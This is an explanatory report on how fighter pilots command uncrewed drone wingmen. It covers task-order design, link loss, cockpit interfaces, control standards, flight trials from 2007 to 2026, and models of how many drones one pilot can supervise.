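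Eight German air force aircrew, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado, tested the planner in a simulator. Each flew two missions with it and two in which they arranged the tasks by hand, and new missile sites appeared during the missions. For most orders the planner made little difference, saving 0.9 seconds on average. That average leaves out every order that took more than 20 seconds, and it understates the benefit because far more of these came from the missions without the planner. The slow orders were mostly ones that other tasks depended on, and for these the planner was clearly faster.

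Team orders saved more time. Planning a job for several aircraft took 9.5 seconds less with one team order than with separate orders, and the crews used team orders for 81 per cent of such jobs. The planner turned these orders into 105 individual tasks, and three pilots moved nine of them to another aircraft. The planner had given all nine to the pilot's own fighter, but the pilots did not want to do them themselves. A future planner may therefore need to learn which jobs a commander prefers to keep.

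The crews made three planning errors by hand and two with the planner. Finding and correcting an error took about 180 seconds by hand and about 20 with the planner, which pointed out the conflict. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Five errors are too few to show that the planner prevents mistakes, but the gap in correction time is a good reason to provide immediate warnings.

The results come from favourable conditions, since much of the work of flying the fighter and running its radar was automatic, and neither the planner nor the drones had built-in failures. Heilemann and colleagues also warn that giving an order may take too long in an emergency, so the planner may have to help create the plan.

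### One order from start to finish

Suppose a pilot wants a wingman to search a valley that is 20 kilometres long and 10 wide, and starts 60 kilometres ahead of the wingman. In the Munich cockpit, the pilot selects the valley on the map and a ring of possible actions appears. After choosing a search, the pilot can change its settings, some of which have default values based on interviews with German fighter pilots. A timeline then shows what each wingman is already scheduled to do, and offers slots only on aircraft with the right sensor.

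The software next has to check whether the order is feasible. Take a wingman that flies at 200 metres a second and can search the valley in two passes. These figures are illustrative:

- flight to the valley: 60,000 / 200 = 300 seconds
- two passes of 20 kilometres: 40,000 / 200 = 200 seconds, plus 30 for the turn
- flight to its next task, 50 kilometres away: 50,000 / 200 = 250 seconds

The wingman would reach its next task after 13 minutes. If that task is to start jamming a radar in 12 minutes, the wingman would be a minute late. The planner can delay the jamming and everything that depends on it. If the pilot has fixed the jamming time, the software should report the conflict and offer alternatives, such as a smaller search area or another wingman.

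Once the pilot confirms the order, the data link carries it to the wingman, which acknowledges it. The wingman's software breaks the task into steps. Dudek and Schulte do this with behaviour trees, which are branching sets of conditions and actions that the software works through repeatedly. If a new radar appears, the software can switch from the search branch to an avoidance branch. Engineers can attach an explanation to each branch so the drone can report why it turned away.

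Dudek and Schulte suggest showing the pilot the planned steps before the task starts, then the current action and any change in the chance of success. Afterwards, the pilot would learn whether the task succeeded and what resources it used. With several wingmen, these reports could become a burden. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force warned in December 2026 of "drowning people in the data" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). One remedy would be to report only changes that affect the plan and let the pilot ask for the rest.

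The pilot can change the order at any time, and the new version goes through the same checks. If the pilot cancels the order, the wingman has no task, so the designers must specify what it does next, such as rejoining the fighter.

Some chains of command include more people. *Potential of the Unmanned Wingman in Manned-Unmanned Teaming Tested in Flight* (Mehling, Viertler and Paul) describes German helicopter trials in 2018 in which the commander gave tasks to an operator in the cabin. The operator controlled the drone, and a ground station cleared the operator's instructions. Extra people can catch mistakes, but a fighter pilot would often have no time to wait for them.

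### Delay, jamming and ambiguity

Delay matters much less for a task order than for remote piloting, because the wingman steers itself. But the target may move while the pilot is entering the order. In 20 seconds, a truck at 20 metres a second covers 400 metres and a fighter at 300 metres a second covers 6 kilometres. Orders against moving targets should therefore refer to a track that the wingman keeps updating, although the wingman could still pursue a target that doesn't exist if the track is false.

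Jamming can block the acknowledgement as well as the order. Either way, the pilot hears nothing and will probably send the order again. Repeating "fly heading 120" is harmless, but repeating "turn right 30 degrees" could turn the wingman by 60 degrees. Designers can prevent a double turn by numbering each order, so that the software recognises a duplicate. More acknowledgements can't remove all uncertainty about whether a message arrived, because the last one may always go missing.

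A cancellation that doesn't arrive is more dangerous, because the wingman continues a task the pilot believes it has dropped. An expiry time on the original order limits how long this can last. If permission to search the valley expires after ten minutes, the wingman will leave then, even when the pilot can't contact it.

A wingman can misunderstand an ambiguous order even over a perfect link. "Search this area" doesn't specify whether one pass is enough or whether the wingman should stay until it finds something. "Avoid the radar" is unclear if there are two radars on the map. Software can reduce such misunderstandings by drawing the planned route before the wingman flies it. But checking the drawing takes the pilot time, and a plausible route can still be based on a misreading of the order.

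### When the link fails

A wingman that loses contact can finish its task, circle, climb or turn back to regain the link, rejoin the fighter, or fly home. Planners have to choose in advance, and the best choice depends on what the wingman is doing at the time. A wingman scouting alone might as well finish its search, while one flying close to the fighter first needs to move to a safe distance.

If a wingman loses contact with the pilot, the simplest rule is for it to go home, but this lets an enemy remove wingmen from the fight just by jamming them. Wingmen that carry on remain useful, but they may act on a plan that the pilot has abandoned. The limits in the original order therefore have to remain in force when nobody can add new ones. It is harder to decide what a wingman should do if it loses contact after receiving an order to attack, and the answer depends on the rules for releasing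 weapons.

The software also has to determine when a link has failed. Contact can drop out briefly, for example when a turning aircraft's body blocks its antenna. If the software waits only 5 seconds before treating the link as lost, such gaps could repeatedly interrupt the mission. If it waits 2 minutes, a wingman at 200 metres a second flies 24 kilometres before it reacts.

The pilot needs to know whichever rule applies, to predict where a wingman that has lost contact will go and keep other aircraft out of its way. The wingman must also be able to carry out the rule. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland. A software fault stopped it from turning back by itself as it should have, and it flew about 37 kilometres, into restricted airspace near Washington, before its operators regained control.

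An uncrewed wingman that loses contact may also be damaged or have a failed sensor. Flying's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* describes work by the American company Merlin Labs on software that detects faults, recovers from failures and adapts to a changed mission.

### Tablet, display, switches or voice

Trevithick reports that work on controlling CCAs has so far focused on tablet-like touchscreens. A separate tablet is easy to try in an older jet because engineers don't have to redesign the built-in displays. Singsit (2026) reports in *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* that a tablet helped an F-35 command an MQ-20 drone in a 2026 demonstration. The table compares a separate tablet with the main alternatives, mostly based on engineering judgement.

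| Interface | Time with eyes inside the cockpit | Main risks of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tablet | Long, since the pilot looks down at a separate screen | Wrong touch; a picture that differs from the aircraft's own |
| Built-in touchscreen | Long for complex orders, but other information is close by | Wrong touch during vibration or hard turns |
| Stick and throttle switches | Short for a few memorised orders, longer when steering a cursor | Right button with the wrong mode or wingman selected |
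| Voice | Short, apart from checking the result | Misheard words; speech distorted by high g; a busy radio |

The time a pilot takes to assign an order matters even when the autopilot is flying. Most orders in the Munich experiment took less than 20 seconds to assign, but a fighter flying at 250 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in 20 seconds. The pilots did not necessarily look at the screen throughout, so the assignment time is only a rough guide to how long they would stop looking outside.

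Voice did badly in an experiment that Steven Levulis and colleagues published in 2018, despite looking attractive in the table. People in a simulated helicopter supervised three drones, classified their photographs, watched for warnings and answered the radio. They performed better and reported lower workload with touch, or with a choice of touch and voice, than with voice alone. The result may not apply to fighter pilots, who need their hands for the stick and throttle and may be turning hard. Dudek and Schulte have tested voice and touch for assigning tasks in a fighter cockpit, and they say the benefits of each are still being researched.

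A sensible design would probably combine switches, touch and voice. A switch suits an urgent order such as "come back", which the pilot must be able to give at high g. Touch suits an order that refers to a place on the map, and voice suits a small change such as "search lower". The display should confirm which wingman received each order.

Mehling and colleagues found that watching a drone's live video also increased the operator's risk of motion sickness, because the picture moved independently of the helicopter. A commander who receives a still image of the landing zone, or a message that it is clear, avoids this risk and has less to watch.

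### Handing a wingman to another commander

Trevithick reports that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones during a mission. Suppose a Navy pilot who is short of fuel hands over a wingman that is searching the valley to an Air Force pilot. The Air Force pilot needs to know the wingman's task, limits, fuel and weapons, and what it will do if the link fails. The transfer must also take effect at the same moment in both cockpits and on the wingman. Otherwise the wingman might receive conflicting orders from two commanders, or have no commander.

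Giving orders to an uncrewed wingman requires a shared standard for control messages. NATO's STANAG 4586 grades how much control another operator can have over a drone, from receiving its sensor data at the lowest levels to controlling the whole aircraft, including launch and recovery, at the highest. Mehling and colleagues argue that these grades are of little use for crewed-uncrewed teaming because they do not describe how much the drone can do by itself, how much work it creates for the operator or how it copes with faults. For example, a drone that needs constant waypoints and one that accepts the order "search this area" could both have the highest grade.

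The US Air Force has a separate standard for connecting autonomy software to aircraft, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). Smith (2026), in *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*, reported its public release in July 2026. A-GRA separates mission software from the systems that keep the aircraft flying safely, so engineers can update tactics without affecting airworthiness. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* page states that developers can move autonomy software between aircraft in hours rather than months. It also lists a flight in which an Anduril FQ-44 prototype switched from Shield AI's software to Anduril's own.

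The standard can also speed up changes in the cockpit. An official told Military Embedded Systems that replacing a human-machine interface used to take four months and now took less than five hours in the laboratory. Air forces could therefore try several ways of giving orders before choosing one.

However, easy replacement can make a wingman's behaviour harder for the pilot to predict. Two companies' programs may both accept "search this area" but fly different routes, report different things and stop searching at different points. A pilot who is used to one may misjudge the other, particularly after a transfer in mid-flight. The standards need to define what each task means and when it ends, as well as the message format. Pilots also need to know which software a wingman is running. The same applies in Europe, where manufacturers are starting to integrate autonomy software into their own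 prototypes, according to Shephard Media's *AI mission-autonomy software integration and partnerships see progress across CCA efforts*. If each country defines its tasks differently, a French pilot who takes over a German remote carrier could find that it carries out a familiar order in an unexpected way.

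## What flight trials with fighters and drones have shown

Pilots have given orders to drones from the cockpits of fast jets since at least 2007. Air forces and manufacturers call nearly all such flights "teaming", including some in which a fighter and a drone merely flew side by side. Five steps, each harder than the one before, make the flights easier to compare:

1. The crewed aircraft flies near a drone.
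2. The crew receives the drone's data, such as video.
3. The crew sends orders to one drone, which carries them out.
4. The crew sends orders to several drones.
5. The crew does so against a live opponent, meaning a real pilot or air defence crew who is free to react.

The pilot begins to command only at the third step. The fourth divides the pilot's attention, and the fifth adds surprises that nobody scripted.

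Only real drones count towards the fourth step here. Simulated ones can take up as much of a pilot's attention, so they are useful for studying workload, but they lose contact or drift off course only if programmed to. The table gives the highest step each trial reached in the air, as far as the organisers have disclosed. A dash means no crewed aircraft appears to have flown with the drones.

| Trial | Who gave the orders | Real drones | Step |
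|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, March 2007 | Tornado pilot | 1 converted airliner | 3 |
| France, 2014 and 2020 | Ground station | 1 nEUROn | 1 |
| Germany, September 2018 | Helicopter commander, through an operator in the cabin | 1 small helicopter | 3 |
| Airbus, Baltic, 2018 | Commander in a crewed command aircraft | 5 target drones | 4 |
| Airbus, Finland, 2022 | Crew of a business jet | 5 target drones | 4 |
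| US Air Force, announced July 2025 | F-16C and F-15E pilots | 2 XQ-58A each | 4 |
| US, October 2025 and February 2026 | F-22 pilot | 1 MQ-20 | 3 |
| US Navy, December 2025 | Simulated F/A-18 | 2 target drones | – |
| US, summer 2026 | Not the fighters alongside | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A | 1 |
| US Air Force, early October 2026 | F-22 pilot | 1 YFQ-44A | 3 |
| US Air Force, 26 October 2026 | Probably an operator on the ground | 2 FQ-44A | – |

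### One real drone and three simulated ones

The British trial is the oldest in the table and still one of the most informative. *In-flight demo of multiple unmanned aircraft autonomy system* (2007) reports that QinetiQ, the defence research company that built the system, had already flown a BAC One-Eleven airliner as a stand-in for a drone, with an operator directing it and a group of simulated drones. In the next flights, the commander was in a fast jet. GeoConnexion (2007) published the company's announcement of these flights on 4 April, which dates them to late March.

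Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, a Royal Air Force test pilot, flew a Tornado F2 with a modified cockpit, which represented a single-seat fighter. From the Tornado, he controlled an airliner for the middle section of each flight, as Innovations Report's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple unmanned aircraft* describes. A crew on the airliner handled take-off and landing and monitored safety. Blythe also commanded three simulated drones, whose software ran on hardware in the back of the airliner. The airliner and the three drones appeared on his screens as separate aircraft, and he did not know which one was real, according to The Engineer's *Flight plan*.

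Blythe sent the group into an area to find simulated moving ground targets. The drones' software divided up the search, reorganised the group as the mission progressed and sent images back to the Tornado. Blythe ranked the targets and authorised simulated attacks.

David Walker, the team's technical leader, told The Engineer that the team particularly wanted to know how controlling the drones would affect the pilot's workload. The main public evidence is Blythe's remark in FlightGlobal's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial* that the drones were "no more difficult a demand than operating a sensor like a targeting pod". This is encouraging, but it is one test pilot's opinion, and the crew had rehearsed the mission in a simulator with the same software. A targeting pod can also take up a good deal of a pilot's attention, particularly in a single-seat aircraft.

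Hiding which drone was real was a good precaution because it kept Blythe from giving that drone special treatment. Communications were less realistic. The software for all four drones was on one airliner, so their messages to each other did not have to travel between aircraft that were turning, blocking each other's antennas or flying out of range. The team also kept the aircraft within a few tens of kilometres of each other to protect the data link.

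Gangl and colleagues later cited the trial as a flight test of team orders, which they tried only in a simulator in their own research in Munich.

### German helicopters and Airbus's target drones

In September 2018 the German armed forces and the company ESG flew a crewed UH-1D helicopter with a 150-kilogram uncrewed one at Manching in Bavaria. The commander gave orders through an operator in the cabin, while a safety pilot in the other seat flew the helicopter. The ground station monitored the drone while it carried out its tasks, because the commander had no means of doing so.

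Mehling and colleagues describe two kinds of flight. In one, the crewed helicopter joined the drone and held formation 100 metres away for about 20 seconds. In the other, the drone flew ahead to film a landing zone, and the commander watched the video on a cockpit display before the crewed helicopter arrived.

The crew felt more comfortable the closer they flew to the drone, because they could see small changes in its path and react sooner. This may not apply to jets. The helicopters flew in formation at 40 to 60 knots, and at 50 knots an aircraft takes about four seconds to cover 100 metres. A fighter at 250 metres a second covers the same distance in less than half a second, which leaves the pilot almost no time to react.

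Two test pilots and four flight test engineers answered survey questions. Mehling and colleagues discuss the respondents' impressions rather than workload scores. They concluded that a helicopter crew could already benefit from one drone, but that directing several from the cockpit would require more automation, including software that detects and handles faults.

Airbus reached the fourth step the same year with simpler drones. A commander in a crewed aircraft over the Baltic controlled five Do-DT25s, jet drones that Airbus builds as practice targets. According to Airbus (2018), the flights were meant partly to check the data link and the human-machine interface. Airbus (2022) reports further flight tests in 2021 and 2022.

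The largest European demonstration took place at Rovajärvi, Finland, in 2022 and simulated an attack on a fictional warlord's air defences. Five Do-DT25 drones flew ahead of the crewed aircraft. Two carried receivers that detect radar transmissions and could show roughly where the missile batteries were, and the other three had cameras to confirm the positions. The crew of a Learjet 35 commanded all five drones (Airbus, *European premiere*, 2022).

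Aerospace Testing International's *Airbus leads large-scale military exercise of teaming with unmanned drones* describes a simulated attack in which fighter crews destroy air defences. A Learjet business jet stood in for one fighter, and another existed only on screens in a visitors' tent. The flight showed that five real drones with different sensors could share information over one network and act on a crew's orders. It is weaker evidence about a pilot alone in a fighter, since the Learjet has room for several people and does not make 9g turns.

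### Rafale, Eurofighter and Gripen

France has flown a more advanced drone with its fighters, but operators controlled it from a ground station. Dassault led the six-country European project that built the drone, a stealthy combat demonstrator called nEUROn that first flew in 2012. In March 2014 it flew in formation with a Rafale and a Falcon 7X business jet for nearly two hours over the Mediterranean. In February 2020 it flew a tactical scenario with five Rafales and an AWACS radar aircraft. These flights gave France experience of flying a combat drone with fighters, but not of a Rafale pilot directing one.

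In Britain, BAE Systems and QinetiQ have tested the control of drones from a Eurofighter Typhoon in Project Hera. Janes reported that the tests were entirely simulated and that live trials were expected in 2026. The tests used simulated military data links, including Link 16, and covered the interface and orders that state only an aim, which BAE calls "goal-based autonomy". BAE's June 2026 demonstration of a Eurofighter directing uncrewed wingmen was also in a simulator. Hera therefore ranks below the first step, even though it covered several drones, because its tests involved no flying.

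In November 2026 Airbus paused work on its Wingman, a large drone meant to fly with the Eurofighter, because it could not have been ready by the German air force's new deadline. The company is concentrating on another design, Ravenstorm.

The Gripen E flights with Helsing's Centaur do not belong on the scale because the pilot had no drone to command. Saab made the first three flights, which tested long-range combat, between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Centaur flew the fighter, but the pilot could take back control. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D, and Saab varied the starting distances and speeds.

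Centaur faced a live opponent, which none of the European teaming trials had included. The US Air Force had done something similar at close range in 2023, when software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Software that can fight another aircraft could make a wingman more capable and relieve a pilot of some flying. But the pilot in the Gripen supervised only that aircraft, and neither set of flights tested whether a pilot could follow several aircraft at once, notice that one had misinterpreted an order, and change the plan while fighting.

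### The American flights

In July 2025, the US Air Force Research Laboratory announced that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, jet drones made by Kratos, during an air combat training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. These flights are the clearest public example of fighter pilots commanding more than one real drone. The announcement included no measure of workload or of how well the teams fought.

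More is known about the equipment used in the F-22's flights with the MQ-20, a General Atomics jet drone that stands in for newer uncrewed wingmen. Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division led the first flight, in which the pilot used a tablet (Breaking Defense, 2025). The F-22 also carried a computing module that makes new software easier to install, according to TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force demonstrates manned-unmanned teaming capabilities* reports that the pilot directed the drone through "a specific mission profile".

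That flight took place over Nevada on 21 October 2025. Its main purpose was to test whether the two aircraft could communicate reliably, according to Alert 5's *GA-ASI’s MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot*. In a second demonstration, at Edwards Air Force Base in February 2026, the pilot changed the MQ-20's waypoints, sent it on combat air patrol and ordered what General Atomics called an engagement of an airborne threat. Both flights reached the third step, but the second is better evidence that a wingman can carry out a range of tasks.

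Singsit reported in June 2026 that the F-35's demonstration with the MQ-20, also at Edwards, tested a data link that works beyond the line of sight. Such a link would let a pilot direct a drone that is behind mountains or over the horizon. It is unclear whether the F-35 was airborne, so this demonstration is not in the table. If the jet was on the ground, the test could still have checked the tablet and the link, but not how a pilot manages the drone while flying.

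The aircraft that the US Air Force is buying took these steps later. In February 2026 Air Force Times reported that General Atomics' YFQ-42A had followed an operator's commands for more than four hours, but the operator was on the ground. That summer the YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A flew alongside crewed fighters, which did not control them. In September Anduril was still working towards a true teaming demonstration, according to *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026).

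In early October, an F-22 pilot directed a single YFQ-44A through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks, the first time a fighter pilot had directed one of the new wingmen in flight (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The flight went no further on the scale than the MQ-20 flights, but it used the fighter and one of the drones that the Air Force intends to pair in service. Three months earlier, a YFQ-44A had fired a missile at a digital target while a human oversaw the release, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

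### Who commanded the two-drone flight?

On 26 October 2026 two FQ-44As, both flown by Shield AI's Hivemind software, flew in formation over the Nevada Test and Training Range and practised tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, described it as the first "multi-ship" flight by CCAs. The flight came weeks after the F-22's demonstration, but it did not take the next step of having a fighter pilot command two wingmen.

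The evidence suggests that the commander was on the ground. According to the summary above *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), a Greek aviation magazine's article on the flight, the drones followed general instructions from an operator on the ground. The magazine produced that summary with AI and warns that it may contain mistakes, so it is weak evidence by itself. But none of the coverage mentions a crewed fighter giving orders, which the Air Force and the companies would have had every reason to publicise. Until they do, the flight is best read as a test of whether two drones can coordinate with each other.

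Coordination between drones still matters to a future mission commander, because if two wingmen can keep formation and divide a tactic between them, the pilot can give the pair one order instead of two. Testing would speed up if the Air Force could fly, update the software overnight and fly again the next day. Shield AI's Todd Wesley said it was nearing that point, according to Lenta.ru's *Ведомые БПЛА ВВС США выполнили совместные маневры воздушного боя* (2026).

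Like the British trial, a US Navy test in December 2025 mixed real and simulated aircraft, but in this case the drones were real. Shield AI (2026) reported that Hivemind flew two BQM-177A target drones at the Point Mugu range in California. According to NAVAIR (2026), the Navy's aviation procurement command, both the F/A-18 directing them and their two opponents were simulated. The test was therefore better for studying the drones, but worse for studying the pilot, than the British trial, in which the pilot was in the air and most of the drones were simulated.

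### Evidence on workload and combat value

Most of these trials were engineering tests. They showed that a fighter's equipment could send an order, that a drone's software could carry it out, and that several drones could share one network. Simulators alone cannot establish this, because a real antenna or radio may behave in ways nobody thought to model. But these results do not show that a pilot can manage the workload, since commanding a drone can be overloading even when it follows every order.

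For evidence on workload, the British trial has Blythe's comparison with a targeting pod, and the German trial has the impressions of a few specialists. Neither team published a comparison of the same crews with and without drones, as the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate team did for its software in 1998. The American announcements contain even less evidence. When Lockheed Martin called its tablet "simple and intuitive" after the first F-22 flight with the MQ-20, it was describing a design goal. A useful trial would record how often the pilot missed a radio call, strayed from the planned height or overlooked a new threat, first alone and then with one, two and more wingmen.

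Combat value is harder to measure. It requires an opponent who is trying to win, and enough engagements to separate the effect of the wingmen from luck. Suppose a fighter wins half its engagements alone and would win 70 per cent with two wingmen. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers would need about this many engagements of each kind:

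- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.5)² = 90

That makes 180 engagements in all, or 45 sorties with four engagements each, for a single combination of software, tactics and number of wingmen. If the improvement were only 10 percentage points, testers would need almost 800. These figures assume that the engagements are independent, but pilots learn from one to the next, so the number needed could be higher.

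No public flight trial of crewed-uncrewed teaming has come close to this. Air forces will therefore have to make most of these comparisons in simulators, and use flights to check that the simulated drones, links and pilots behave like real ones. The British team could have made this check in 2007, because it ran the same software in its simulator and in the air. A published comparison of Blythe's workload in the two settings would have shown how far to trust simulator results for a pilot with four drones.

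## How many uncrewed wingmen one pilot can command

In 2007 Squadron Leader Blythe directed four drones, three of them simulated. In 2025 two American fighter pilots each directed two real drones. Neither trial established the span of control, which is the largest number of uncrewed wingmen one person can direct without mission performance falling below an acceptable level.

The number of uncrewed wingmen one pilot can command depends on the task, the wingmen's autonomy and how much loss of performance the commander will accept. A pilot might easily look after eight decoys on fixed routes but struggle with two wingmen hunting mobile missile launchers. One drone may need a dozen waypoints to carry out a search that a more autonomous drone can do from a single order. A commander can also leave a cheap decoy unattended for longer than a wingman carrying half the formation's missiles. Simulator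 studies have therefore produced estimates from 1 to 12 drones per operator, according to a review in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008).

### The fan-out formula

Robotics researchers estimate the span of control with a formula called fan-out, which they first developed for ground robots. It uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a drone can be left alone before its performance drops below a set standard, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person needs to bring it back up to that standard.

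Suppose the pilot has just finished helping one drone. It will need no more help for NT seconds. Every other drone takes IT seconds of the pilot's attention, so the pilot can help NT/IT others in the gap. Adding the first drone gives the total:

- number of drones = NT/IT + 1
- with NT = 60 seconds and IT = 15 seconds: 60/15 + 1 = 5

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. The result also assumes that the pilot turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) for two common delays, when the pilot is busy with another drone and when the pilot has not noticed that a drone needs help.

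- number of drones = NT/(IT + WT) + 1
- with a wait of 15 seconds: 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3

The formula counts the time a drone waits in a queue as time used by the pilot, even though the pilot spends it on another drone. This waiting time is better understood as a penalty for leaving drones below the standard. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a cautious upper limit rather than a forecast.

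A fighter pilot also has an aircraft to fly. In the last example, each drone takes up 30 seconds of a 60 + 15 + 15 = 90-second cycle. If the pilot can spare only half of each cycle for drones, those 45 seconds are enough for 45/30 = 1.5 drones. In practice, that is one wingman with some time left over, or two that the pilot regularly neglects. Even 1.5 may be too high, because a wingman that needs help while the pilot is dodging a missile will wait much longer than 15 seconds.

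The number of wingmen a pilot can manage depends as much on the acceptable standard of work as on the pilot's speed. If the commander tolerates a less precise search, so that each wingman can be left unattended for 120 seconds instead of 60, the same half-occupied pilot can manage 2.5 wingmen.

People also cannot work at full capacity for long. Five drones needing 15 seconds each would keep the operator busy for an entire 75-second cycle. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Applying that limit reduces the original five drones to 3.5, before allowing for waiting or flying.

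### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses averages, but several wingmen may need help at once. Two searching the same valley, for example, may detect a new radar at the same moment. If all five drones in the first example need help together, the last one waits a minute while the pilot deals with the others, and at 200 metres a second it flies 12 kilometres in that time.

Switching from one drone to another also takes time and mental effort, because the pilot has to remember what the second drone was doing and why. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this delay separately because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation.

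They also assumed that the drones were identical and did independent jobs. In an attack on air defences, though, one wingman might jam a radar while another approaches the target. If the jammer is late, the attacker must be late too, so a problem with one aircraft becomes a problem with two. Sometimes the pilot can solve both with a single decision to delay the attack.

A pilot can command considerably more wingmen if they coordinate among themselves. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) points out that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when each works alone, but more slowly when one command directs several. If a 15-second order can direct three wingmen, the pilot in the first example could command 15 drones instead of five, but only as long as none needs individual attention.

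Neglect time also conflates how long a drone can safely work alone with how long the person is willing to leave it. A pilot who distrusts a wingman may check it every 20 seconds even though it could go 60 without help, which cuts the original five drones to 20/15 + 1 = 2.3. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) separated the two and predicted the results of three experiments more accurately than the older formulas, which were too optimistic. With group orders, people could run larger teams but saw less of what each robot was doing and had less control over it.

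### Experiments with operators on the ground

The table shows who took part in the main experiments, how many vehicles each person controlled, and whether that person also had an aircraft to fly.

| Experiment | Participants | Vehicles per person | Also flying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on air defences | 12, mostly cadets and officers | 4 simulated drones | No |
| Search of a mock town | 2 developers of the system | About 100 real and simulated robots | No |
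| Parcel delivery | Professional drone pilots | 25–30, then 80–100 simulated drones | No |
| Air combat | 9 former military pilots | 3 simulated drones | Yes |
| Munich fighter simulator | 8 German air force aircrew | 3 simulated drones; later also swarms | Yes, mostly on autopilot |
| Munich helicopter simulator | 5 military helicopter pilots | Up to 7 simulated drones | No |

All the largest numbers come from people with no aircraft of their own to fly.

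In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, operators directed drones attacking air defences. The drones took off with a complete plan, but the operators had to revise it when targets or threats changed, and also had to answer questions from a simulated superior. Each of four three-person groups used a different level of software support. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

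Drones that needed help waited mainly because the operator hadn't noticed the problem. This accounted for an average of 264 seconds of waiting, compared with 35 seconds in the queue. The simulation ran several times faster than real life, so the ratio is more informative than the seconds. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, the estimated number of drones per operator in the busier session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest drop was at the highest level of automation.

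The software at the second-highest level predicted busy periods and suggested schedule changes to relieve them, but this help backfired. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and missed drones that needed attention, and the researchers concluded that they were not controlling their four drones effectively. Each group had only three people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but an assistant could plausibly endanger a pilot in the same way by drawing them into endless replanning.

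*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) gives a far larger number, concluding that one person can supervise 100 robots. At a DARPA field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two commanders took turns sending ground and air robots through a mock town to gather information and find a target. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. Eight orders in a prepared plan could launch dozens of robots, which then found their own routes.

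An algorithm estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, speech and noise. It classed 377 of 12,181 estimates, or about 3 per cent, as overload. That share rose to 16 per cent during a 35-minute period when visitors came to watch and the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. The longest unbroken spell of overload that day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. It came after the visitors had left, while the commander was trying to work out how many robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

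A period of overload that long could outlast an encounter between two fighters, but at Fort Campbell it did little harm. The robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each, and one that got stuck could usually wait. Other team members changed batteries and watched for safety problems. Both commanders had also worked on the project for four years, so they knew the system far better than a new user would. The workload figures are also uncertain, because the headset had no eye tracker and the researchers had to estimate visual workload with a model.

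*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence against any fixed limit. Pilots from the delivery company Wing supervised simulated fleets with either 25 to 30 or 80 to 100 drones in the air, and their overall workload did not differ significantly. The larger fleet always came in the second session, so practice may have hidden some of the extra work. Still, the result makes sense because the drones flew their deliveries unaided, while the pilots watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and could pause operations if necessary. One decision to pause for a storm covers 100 drones as easily as 30, but a fighter pilot under attack cannot pause operations.

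Several drones are much harder to follow when each one is doing something different. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) reports a study in which 26 students watched recordings of simulated missions, with drones displaying explanations of their actions. When several events happened at once, 83 per cent of the students could not understand or check them all. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang then changed the display to give a full explanation only when a drone had low confidence in its decision. This leaves less to read, but the display would not draw extra attention to a drone that was confident but wrong.

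### Experiments with fighter and helicopter crews

The air combat experiment in the table comes closest to a mission commander's job. Each pilot flew a simulated fighter and directed three drones against four enemy aircraft, with ten minutes to destroy them before a friendly bomber arrived. Orders to the drones ranged from "turn left" to "attack target". In *Reshaping Airpower*, Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020) used video of these flights to build a computer model of the pilot's tasks and gave each task a workload score.

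In the model, average workload was 34 without drones and 42 with three, on a scale where 60 marks overload. In a typical run with three drones, workload briefly passed 60 when radio messages arrived during the fighting, while without drones it peaked at 47. A pilot with three wingmen might cope well until the controller calls during a fight, and the researchers expect more radio traffic in real operations than in their scenario.

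The model's pilot was also much more successful with the three drones. On average, 1.6 of the four enemy aircraft survived, compared with 3.8 when the pilot fought alone. Much of this gain presumably came from having four armed aircraft instead of one, and the case without drones was tested only in the model. To find the best number of wingmen, researchers would have to compare three with two and four.

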